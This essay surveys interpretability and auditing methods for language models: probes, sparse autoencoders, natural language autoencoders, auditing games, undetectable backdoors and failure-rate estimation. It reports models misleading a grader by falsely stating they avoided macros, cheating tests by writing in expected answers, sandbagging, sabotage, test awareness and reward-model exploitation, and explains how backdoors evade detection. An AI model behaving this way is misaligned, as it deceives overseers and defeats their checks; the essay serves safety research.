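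The team used one layer of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. It disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It also made some harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words they contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other data sets, with disguises that were not in the training prompts.

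Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the linear probe scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. Probes that combined about 20 features could fit them, but were distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe with only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

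A little algebra explains how a probe can succeed without any list of features. Suppose the activations h are a sum of features with strengths f and directions d, plus an unexplained remainder r. The probe's weights w then give a score, up to a constant, of

w · h = f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · r

So the linear probe adds up a contribution from every feature, including any that the dictionary has missed, and training finds the weights without identifying the features. An SAE probe with 20 features keeps only 20 of these contributions, and the ones it loses mattered here. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its performance on the new prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

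This result doesn't show that the features are wrong, because "harmful intent" may be a loose mixture of many things that even a perfect dictionary would have no single entry for. The SAE may also have learned the relevant features badly. The team couldn't tell which explanation was right, but the difference matters little to someone who needs a monitor.

The SAE did help to clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which worked because only the harmless set contained questions in an early version of the data. The team removed such shortcuts before the comparison. If they hadn't, the linear probe would presumably have learned the shortcuts too and done worse on new prompts, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAE contributed.

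Other comparisons from that period mostly favoured probes. Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research also found probes better at detecting deception, while an Anthropic team found SAEs slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. The interpretability company Goodfire, which tested SAE probes on personal information, argues that most comparisons used clean, well-labelled data and may underestimate SAEs' performance on messier data. That is plausible, but it would make SAEs a specialised tool for monitoring.

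A probe for this layer needs only 3,584 weights, a tiny fraction of the number in an SAE's decoder. It is small because it tests for only one property, and it explains almost nothing about the model. Its size matters mainly because a monitor may have to run on every token.

A probe's main weakness is that someone has to know what to look for and supply examples. This may become harder as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. But if a model never writes down a bad intention, it is hard to label examples of it to train a probe.

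### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in plain English without needing a question or labelled examples. It uses two modified copies of the model. The first reads the activations at one point in a text and writes a few short paragraphs about them. The second tries to rebuild the activations from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activations accurately.

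This reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep them readable by first training both copies on summaries that another Claude model wrote. The finished NLAs capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

An NLA does poorly on the compression standard. Each description is under 500 tokens long, but turning it back into activations requires the second copy, which in the main NLAs contains about two-thirds of the model's layers. An NLA looks much better on the standard of local comprehensibility because anyone can read its descriptions, although a readable description can still be false.

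In one test, the NLA's description of a prompt for a rhyming couplet mentioned a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of such false claims, which stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the input. Nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way, so their error rate is unknown.

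A related tool, the activation oracle, answers specific questions about activations. The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained also gave made-up answers, and rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10%. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes another approach, reading a small set of internal patterns that each correspond to a word the model might be "thinking" without writing it. Claude can report on these patterns when asked but is less able to report on the rest of its processing, so someone who reads only the patterns could miss much of what the model is doing.

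NLAs did help in a new version of the auditing game. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without an NLA, it found the motivation less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE in this version was trained only on generic text. It had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The NLA was also trained only on generic text, but it started as two copies of the audited model, which already contained what that model had learned from the invented documents.

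The result depended on some choices that a real auditor might get wrong. An NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. A grader who knew the answer judged which reports were right. If 13% of reports are right, an auditor who doesn't know the answer has to identify them, and an NLA's description is not enough evidence to do so. When the auditor could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

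### Tracing a bad output

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

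This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data contained faulty examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They then found such examples. Retraining the model without them would be the most direct proof, but finding them is already good evidence.

In another test, researchers rigged Opus 4.6's calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubted that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything.

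To trace one output, a researcher has to understand the few steps that produced it. These steps can be a small part of the model, and it doesn't matter whether the rest has a short description. An account of one output can still mislead if it omits a second cause, so the researchers checked the NLA against other evidence.

### Internal features in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on how it tested the model, included analyses of the model's internals. The third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability* lists some of the SAE features Anthropic used, such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To choose among them, researchers estimated how much each feature affected the model's output. These estimates matter because a feature could also become active when a model merely processes text about manipulation.

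An NLA gave a more specific result for the same model. Anthropic had told the model to complete a training task without macros, which are shortcuts in some software. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA described the model as trying to mislead the grader, although the model never wrote that it was doing so.

Another use is to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. For Opus 4.6, the NLA detected signs of this in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it, in 26% on a standard set of programming problems, and in under 1% of real conversations. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, by Yalvaçer, reports that Anthropic also suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Mythos to see whether its behaviour changed.

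These percentages are rough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA's description of any of them mentioned a test. With that rule, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of transcripts. When they checked the method on 50 ordinary coding sessions, it flagged two, both about designing tests. Fifty sessions are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 10%, so a result of 6% on some test would mean little, though 26% is hard to dismiss.

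In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the model openly wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The NLA therefore missed some cases where the model had stated its suspicion, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Reading every token would take a lot of compute, since a transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce up to 5 million tokens of descriptions.

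Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports that the model sometimes acted recklessly in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 includes the analyses of internals in its discussion of how reliable the alignment assessment is. Their purpose is to check whether the behavioural tests can be trusted, which is a much narrower task than listing everything in the model.

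### Changing a behaviour

Editing a model's activations can both repair the model and test an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the earlier study of how Claude plans the rhyme "rabbit", using Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the NLA's description, converted the old and new descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. With a strong enough edit, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but the change fully worked only about half the time. Some of the other lines were garbled.

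Such an edit could work simply by making the word "mouse" more likely, a problem the next experiment avoided. A prompt asked for an odd number, but the system prompt, which carries the developer's instructions, promised a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and edited the activations to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random edit of the same kind had less effect. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

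Changing a behaviour requires even less understanding than explaining it, because an edit can work for reasons nobody knows. Brevity doesn't matter here either. But a developer does need to know whether the edit changed anything else, and can't learn that from a good explanation of one feature. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to make models more honest by adding a direction associated with honesty. The edited models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and auditors who used this method did worse than those who didn't.

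### When a search finds nothing

A positive finding can lead to a further experiment, such as changing a word in the prompt or editing an activation. A search that finds nothing offers no such test, and its value depends on how often the method misses problems that exist. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a certain flaw with probability p, and the method misses such flaws with probability m. If the method never reports a flaw that isn't there, the probability of the flaw after an unsuccessful search is

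pm / (pm + 1 − p)

With p at 10%, finding nothing with a method that misses 1% of flaws would reduce the probability to about 0.1%, while finding nothing with one that misses 80% would reduce it only to about 8%. If nobody knows m, the auditor can't say how much reassurance the search provides.

Researchers can measure m by planting flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a bias towards Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

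| The auditor's tools | Flaws found | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% | 64.5% |
| Conversation plus summaries of automated behavioural tests | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| Conversation plus the honesty edit | 22.3% | 77.7% |
| Conversation plus openings for replies, written by a second AI | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Conversation plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a second AI | 58.0% | 42.0% |

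The best tools worked without access to the model's internals. SAEs helped little on average, though they made a large difference in one case. With an SAE, the auditor found one model's opposition to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. But the auditor found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either of two tools that needed no access to the internals.

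This doesn't test what a complete list of features could do, because the auditor saw only the features most active on 50 generic prompts. Those might not include any related to a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For example, one model always gave positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped to find this. The auditor also failed to follow up some good evidence. On a model that cheated at impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, the SAE showed features for the format of such problems, but the auditor asked only general questions about coding.

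Miss rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had made the models. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest kind had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a real model doesn't know which kind the model resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that flaws planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely, so real miss rates could be higher.

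Repeating the search helps less than it would if agents failed independently. Bricken and colleagues pooled the findings of many agents, each of which won the original game 13% of the time, and raised the success rate to 42%. Just four independent agents would have had about a 43% chance of at least one success. Agents with the same blind spots tend to fail together, and someone still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

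People can improve on an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. They ran a version of the behavioural audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. The automated auditor clearly identified only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but these got lost when it summarised about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A person who read the most suspicious transcripts correctly identified all five models within two hours.

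That is encouraging, but three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a miss rate as high as 63%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In another game, the UK's AI Security Institute looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. Probes and SAEs helped find them but were fragile and easily thrown off, and the institute found no "silver bullet".

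In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception. Anthropic also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If it is, a miss rate measured on less capable models would be too low for this one.

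## Showing that a behaviour is absent

Every absence claim has the same form. Let S be a set of inputs, f the model and B the set of forbidden outputs. The claim is

for every input x in S, f(x) is not in B

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a model never shows behaviour B on any input in a set S. How hard the claim is to establish depends on S and B. S could be every possible text, or only the questions that customers ask a bank's chatbot. B could be using a word from a banned list, which a simple program can recognise, or trying to deceive the user, which no program can recognise reliably.

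The claim must be slightly weaker for language models. They pick each token at random according to probabilities, which the standard formula never sets to exactly zero. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, any text could follow any prompt. The practical claim is therefore that, for every input in S, the probability of a forbidden output is below some tiny limit.

### What clean tests establish

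Suppose developers draw n inputs at random from the ones the model will meet in use, and none of them leads to a forbidden output. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a million samples show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as three per million. At that rate, a billion uses of the model would produce about 3,000 failures. Lowering this upper bound to one failure per billion uses would take 3 billion samples with no failures. The bound also assumes that testers recognise every failure they see, and it doubles if they miss half.

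A failure rate measured in testing no longer holds if the inputs change. For example, someone who finds one prompt that makes the model misbehave can send it a million times. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) points out that jailbreaks succeed on inputs unlike those used in safety training and testing. Such inputs can also bring back skills that a model seemed in tests to have lost.

Trying every input isn't possible either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 tokens. A computer checking a billion billion of them per second since the Big Bang would have covered about 10^35. Most of these texts are gibberish, but a hidden trigger might well be among them, and excluding them would still leave too many texts to check. If about seven continuations are plausible at each step, which roughly corresponds to a prediction error of 2 nats per token, some 10^87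 plausible texts remain.

### Best-case and worst-case transparency

Researchers who study a model's internals search through its parts instead of its possible inputs. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) distinguishes two levels of success. Best-case transparency means that researchers can pick some piece of the model and understand it, for example by working out what one attention head does. Worst-case transparency means that they can say whether something exists anywhere in the model. For best-case transparency, they can start with the pieces that are easiest to understand, but the piece that matters for a worst-case question may be the hardest to understand.

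Hubinger thinks best-case transparency does little by itself to solve deception. Even if researchers understood most of the important parts, the deception could be in the others, or in how the understood parts interact. One way to reach worst-case transparency is to keep explaining pieces until none are left, then check the whole. Hubinger expects that training a model to be transparent throughout would be easier, but this requires tools that stay accurate after developers train the model to satisfy them. In 2022 Hubinger knew of essentially no progress on such tools.

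Worst-case transparency is even harder if the model is trying to evade it. Hubinger gives the example of a model that behaves well in training only because it understands that it is in training. It could evade researchers' tools without knowing what they are, by following a simple policy of acting cooperatively and thinking about little else until something very strange happens. A tool that works only on models that aren't trying to hide anything can't show that a behaviour is absent, because nobody knows in advance whether a model is trying to hide something.

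A behaviour is absent from a model if no input produces it. Worst-case transparency is a claim about every part of the model rather than every input, so inferring absence from it requires further assumptions.

### What a list of features would have to supply

Under enumerative safety, an auditor checks features instead of inputs. For that check to establish an absence claim, five things must hold:

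- The list covers everything the model computes.
- Whatever the list leaves out is too small to matter, or harmless.
- The labels stay correct on unusual inputs.
- There is a rule for what features do in combination.
- The forbidden behaviour has a definition in terms of features.

Coverage is hard to establish partly because it is unclear how many features the list should contain. Elhage and colleagues noted that anyone extracting features from a model with superposition has to decide how many to look for. No one has shown that a dictionary for a large language model is complete. Lists of neurons and decompositions of the weights can include every part of the layers they cover, but some of their entries are still unexplained.

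The remainder is harder to handle because it must be harmless on every input in S, not just on average. Interference between features that is negligible on ordinary text can be large on a carefully chosen input. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) tested this link in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. The amount of superposition affected how easy the networks were to fool, and making them harder to fool affected the amount of superposition.

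A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the directions of any two features overlap by about 0.2, which is typical of random directions in 20 dimensions. Normally only a few features are active, so the overlaps add up to little. But about 50 of the other features overlap with a given feature in the direction that activates it. Switching on those 50 at a tenth of full strength adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, the same as switching on the given feature fully. For language models, no current method can put a limit on such effects for every input. Even for four small matrices, the best usable limit that Gross and colleagues could prove was about 50 times the true error.

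Labels have the same weakness, since researchers usually derive them from ordinary text and test them on it. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the interpretable networks that researchers substitute for a model's own are fragile under small changes to the input, which an adversary could exploit to make an interpretation misleading. The paper also offers a way to certify when an interpretation can be trusted. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend findings about attention from a single input to every input within a set distance of it. They can guarantee, for example, that the positions that receive the most attention stay the same for all of those inputs. Such guarantees meet the requirement near inputs that someone has already examined, but most unusual inputs are not close to those.

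A rule for combinations matters because networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a single layer that takes in a set of features and computes, for every pair, whether both are present, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. A modified version can carry out large logical circuits in the same way, as long as few features are active at once. A network built like this would detect a dangerous pair without having a neuron dedicated to it.

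An auditor would therefore need a general proof about how features combine, such as a proof that their separate effects simply add up, or that this holds for all but a few pairs. Nobody has such a proof for a language model. *BlockCert* (2025) describes how to certify each block of a transformer separately and combine the certificates into one for the whole model. The combined certificate summarises how the reassembled model performs when researchers replay inputs through it, so it seems closer to a careful test than to a rule for all inputs.

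The remaining requirement, a definition of the behaviour, may be the hardest to meet for the behaviours people worry about most. Olah suggests that safety claims might need to cover only deliberate failures, but adds that it is very unclear how to define "deliberate". Sharkey and colleagues expect it to be difficult to separate features that merely recognise deception from mechanisms that cause it. They point out that a method that flags both can still help to catch the dangerous mechanisms. But such a method cannot show that those mechanisms are absent, because any capable model recognises deception and would be flagged for that alone.

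Other behaviours can't be defined by the model's internals alone because they depend on facts outside the model. Whether a program has a security flaw depends on the program, and a model can introduce a flaw without representing it as one. For an AI agent, deleting a file may be routine or disastrous depending on what the file is for. Sharkey and colleagues note that formal guarantees for agents would have to include a model of their surroundings, which may be too complex to formalise. Narrow topics, such as a particular poison, are the easiest to define.

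### Does the check have to be short?

An auditor doesn't need compression to check a finite table. A computer can go through the million entries of the altered table of sums and confirm that none is negative, even if the entries have nothing in common. Someone could also check 30 million features one at a time if the list met all five requirements. So defenders of long lists can reasonably question the need for a shorter explanation.

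Proponents of compression reply that a model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check one by one. A check that covers N inputs in T steps must settle an average of N/T inputs per step. With 10^470 texts and 10^25 steps, which is more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, that average is 10^445 texts. A single step can settle that many only if the texts share something that decides the question for all of them. A list of features depends on this as much as a short explanation does. Each entry covers every text that activates the feature, which is how 30 million entries can stand in for 10^470 texts.

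However, the shared structure doesn't have to make the whole model shorter. Suppose someone fills the table of sums with a million random 11-bit numbers. Nothing will compress the new table, but we can prove in one line that no entry is above 2,047, because 11 bits can't store a larger number. Similarly, a developer who adds a filter for a banned word can prove that the word never reaches the user, without understanding anything about the model.

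Proving that a behaviour is absent can take a long time even when the system has a short description. A good hash function has a short description, but nobody knows how to prove that no 100-bit input gives a particular 200-bit result except by trying all 2^100 inputs.

An absence claim therefore needs a short argument about one property, and compressing the whole model is neither necessary nor sufficient for such an argument. The compression view is most persuasive about behaviours that no filter can recognise. To show that a model never deceives anyone, the argument would have to account for how the model chooses its answers. It is hard to see how an argument could do this for 10^445 texts at a time unless the model's computation were fairly regular.

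### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

A model may also have a simple structure that its maker has hidden. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loans. The company adds a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that reverses the decision when the application contains a small secret change, such as different last digits in the amount. It then sells the secret to applicants. Random tests won't reveal the backdoor, because almost no ordinary application contains the change.

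Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. One applies to any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The company adds a checker for digital signatures, strings that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If part of an application is a valid signature for the rest, the checker changes the decision. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even after reading its code. But the checker isn't hidden, so an auditor who looked inside and recognised it would know something was wrong, which no feasible amount of testing would have shown.

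The other result removes that option for certain small networks, by hiding the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and all the training data. The main version concerns networks with one hidden layer, whose output is

h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here each gᵢ is a list of random numbers that training never changes, and only the wᵢ are learned. The company follows the training procedure, except that it draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the decision. To tell these numbers from ordinary random ones, an auditor would have to solve problems about high-dimensional grids of points that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. The paper gives a similar construction for ReLU networks, under a different assumption.

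If the assumptions are right, no efficient method can do noticeably better than guessing whether such a network has the backdoor. This applies both to methods that look for short explanations and to methods that list features. An efficient check would approve backdoored networks almost as often as honest ones, so one that never approves a backdoor has to reject nearly all networks of this type, including the honest ones.

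The theorem doesn't show that other kinds of network have the same problem. Developers normally train all of a network's weights after a random start, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. Someone must also plant the backdoor on purpose, and nothing in the theorem suggests that ordinary training would produce one by accident. A client who supplies the random numbers can prevent this particular attack. The theorem does rule out a general-purpose tool that takes the weights of any network from any source and efficiently certifies that it has no backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further, with a backdoor that no detector can find, however much computing power it has.

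### Catching the trigger or removing the backdoor

One response is to ask whether a given input is a trigger, rather than whether the model has one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a function, then receives a random input as the trigger. The attacker must alter the function so that its output changes on the trigger but on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must tell which pair it was given.

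With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is about

1 − (a constant) × d × ε

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of functions is. If the class is rigid and the change is rare, the altered function must look odd. The defender can then learn a more normal function from samples and see whether the two disagree on the given input. Under realistic limits on computing power, this works for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. It fails for logical circuits in general, again under cryptographic assumptions, because the attacker can scramble the circuit.

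For decision trees, the defender can do better by looking at how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each question halves the share of random inputs that continue down a given path. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about 0.1% of random inputs need 20 or more questions. If the trigger takes *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the altered one, the two trees give different answers on at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs. If the attacker may change the answer on only one input in 2^50, and *a* is below 20, *b* must be above 30. The defender can therefore reject any input that takes more than 20 questions, without knowing what the tree is for.

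This is a worst-case guarantee from very little understanding, and Christiano and colleagues would like to see more defences of this kind. But they also report a counterexample, found by Thomas Read, to the hope that checking each part for unusual activity would be enough. It starts with a formula that reads n binary digits and outputs 1 only when the last two are both 1. An attacker adds an exception for the one input in which every digit is 1 except the last. If the formula is written plainly, the exception is a separate part that becomes active on one input in 2^(n−1), so it is easy to spot. However, an equivalent formula mixes the exception into the rest so that every part receives every possible pattern at least an eighth of the time. Each part is as simple as possible and behaves normally even on the trigger. The defender would have to rewrite the formula to see the exception, which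 is some support for looking for a better description of the whole.

A model that becomes uncooperative outside training resembles a backdoored function, but no attacker has had to make that behaviour work on a random trigger, so these guarantees don't carry over directly. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic scrambling, though a trained model might well be obscure in a looser sense. The developer has the full record of training, which may be enough to make up for that obscurity.

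Another response is to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) bases this on a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a table of sums wraps round at 1,000 and has random errors in 0.1% of its entries. Instead of looking up 417 + 58, the user picks a random number u, looks up 417 + u and 58 − u, and then adds the two results with a third lookup. Each lookup has about a 0.1% chance of hitting an error, so the answer is right about 99.7% of the time, even if the entry for 417 and 58 is wrong. Repeating this with a new u each time and taking the most common answer makes it more reliable.

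The user never learns which entries are wrong, and doesn't need a short or readable account of the table. But the trick depends on knowing that the right answers follow the rules of addition. The paper's theorems make similar assumptions, for example that the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. The task must have this kind of regularity, whatever the model is like. Nobody knows a comparable rule for good answers to open-ended questions.

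Backdoors that enter through training data may be easier to deal with than ones planted in the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can influence training only by labelling examples according to a secret rule for what counts as a trigger. If training installs the rule in the model, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction of the rule succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn and failed when it was hard.

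This result is reassuring about what an attacker can hide, but it applies to defenders who already have examples of the trigger. An auditor trying to show that no trigger exists has no such examples. Kaneko states that the result covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists.

### Weaker claims that may be enough

Instead of proving the full claim, a developer may only need to show that a model lacks a specific mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could identify all of a model's components, even rough descriptions might show that none of them relates to bioweapons. The developer could then predict that the model can't help anyone make one. This avoids the problem of separating recognition from intent, because the model would have no components related to the topic. But researchers would still have to identify every component, and the approach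 suits only subjects that a useful model can do without.

Hubinger proposes checking for a precursor, something the bad behaviour requires that is easier to find. A model that deceives its trainers to reach some later goal presumably has to plan far ahead. If researchers could show that a model plans only a short way ahead, they might not have to look for deception. The argument fails if the behaviour can arise without the precursor. Hubinger mentions that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so act as if it had a long one.

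A claim can also keep the behaviour general and restrict the inputs. The 3/n bound is one example, since it covers one distribution of inputs and allows some failures. Mechanistic estimates, which use a model's weights to calculate how often it misbehaves, are meant to support similar claims about much rarer failures. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* offers certificates that an edited model lacks one skill and keeps another for all inputs in a region of its input representation. Such a certificate is stronger than any test within the region. But the region is a set of points in a space of numbers, so someone still has to work out which texts fall inside it, and a reworded request might fall outside it.

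Developers can also make claims about the whole system. With a monitor like the one for decision trees, they can claim that every input in S either leads to an acceptable output or sets off an alarm. Sharkey and colleagues describe another option for safety cases, in which testers with access to a model's internals try hard to make it misbehave but cannot. Users, who have less access, should find it harder still. The strength of this evidence depends on how often such testers miss problems.

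The most practical of the weaker claims may be that a new model is no worse than the last one:

for every input x in S, if the new model's output is in B, so was the old model's

Here the auditor has to understand only the difference between the two models, which can be much smaller than either. For example, a matrix with 3,584 rows and columns has about 12.8 million entries. If fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) changes it by a matrix of rank 16, about 115,000 numbers describe the change, less than 1% as many. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning mostly makes shallow changes to what is already there. A short description of the change can therefore help even an auditor who has given up on finding one for the whole model.

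But a small change to the weights can still have a large effect. Sharkey and colleagues also report that further fine-tuning can easily undo the training that makes models refuse harmful requests. The new model also inherits any flaw in the old one, so the claim is only as good as the reasons for trusting the old version. Those reasons can come from use. If a model has handled a billion independent requests without a failure, and someone would have noticed one, the sampling bound puts its failure rate below about three in a billion. A proof that the new version is no worse would let the developer keep that bound without another billion requests, as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

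## Explanations that only an algorithm reads

The sampling bound makes it impractical to show by testing that a model fails less than once in a trillion uses. A developer might instead be able to calculate the failure rate from the model's weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works mainly on the theory of AI alignment, is trying to work out how. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), an explanation is a formal object that could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand. An algorithm would read it and estimate how often the model does something catastrophic.

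The plan starts with a catastrophe detector C, perhaps a team of AI systems that investigates an output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. If M is the model and D is a distribution of inputs, the quantity to estimate is

E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D

which is the share of inputs that lead to a flagged output. Developers would look for distributions on which this share is high and train the model to lower it. Running the detector on every output in normal use might cost too much, and random tests would hardly ever hit a rare catastrophe.

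In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice that other details didn't fit. Suppose an algorithm finds three neurons that respond to different signs of the date, and determines from the weights that the model misbehaves if all three fire. Testers can then randomise the details they are unsure about, such as the president's name. The algorithm can estimate how often the three neurons would fire together, even if nobody has found an input that makes them do so.

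Nobody even needs to be able to sample from the distribution. One of ARC's examples is a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Developers would want to train this behaviour out of the model without first factoring the number.

### Calculating an average without samples

For example, a small circuit might receive three random bits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and output 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Both bits in a pair are 1 a quarter of the time, so an algorithm that treats the pairs as independent estimates the average output at 1/16. The right answer is 1/8, because both pairs contain x₂. That fact is the explanation, and an algorithm that has it can get 1/8 without running the circuit.

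An explanation reduces computation much more when events are rare. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions hold, each of which holds on one input in a million, and the explanation establishes that they are independent. The failure rate is then 10^−18. Estimating that rate by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, while ARC says that estimating the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. ARC's figure is a little optimistic, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never occurring in a million runs, but even a hundred times as many runs would be a tiny fraction of 10^18.

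The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants "mechanistic" estimates but has not formally defined the word. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Mike Winer gives a working rule, which is never to assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. In Winer's example, every whole number below 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Someone who checks 1,000 random numbers and gets a total of +40 would normally estimate the average at 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats each unchecked number as equally likely to score +1 or −1, so only the checked numbers contribute to the expected total. This gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004, which is more accurate because the real average is very near zero.

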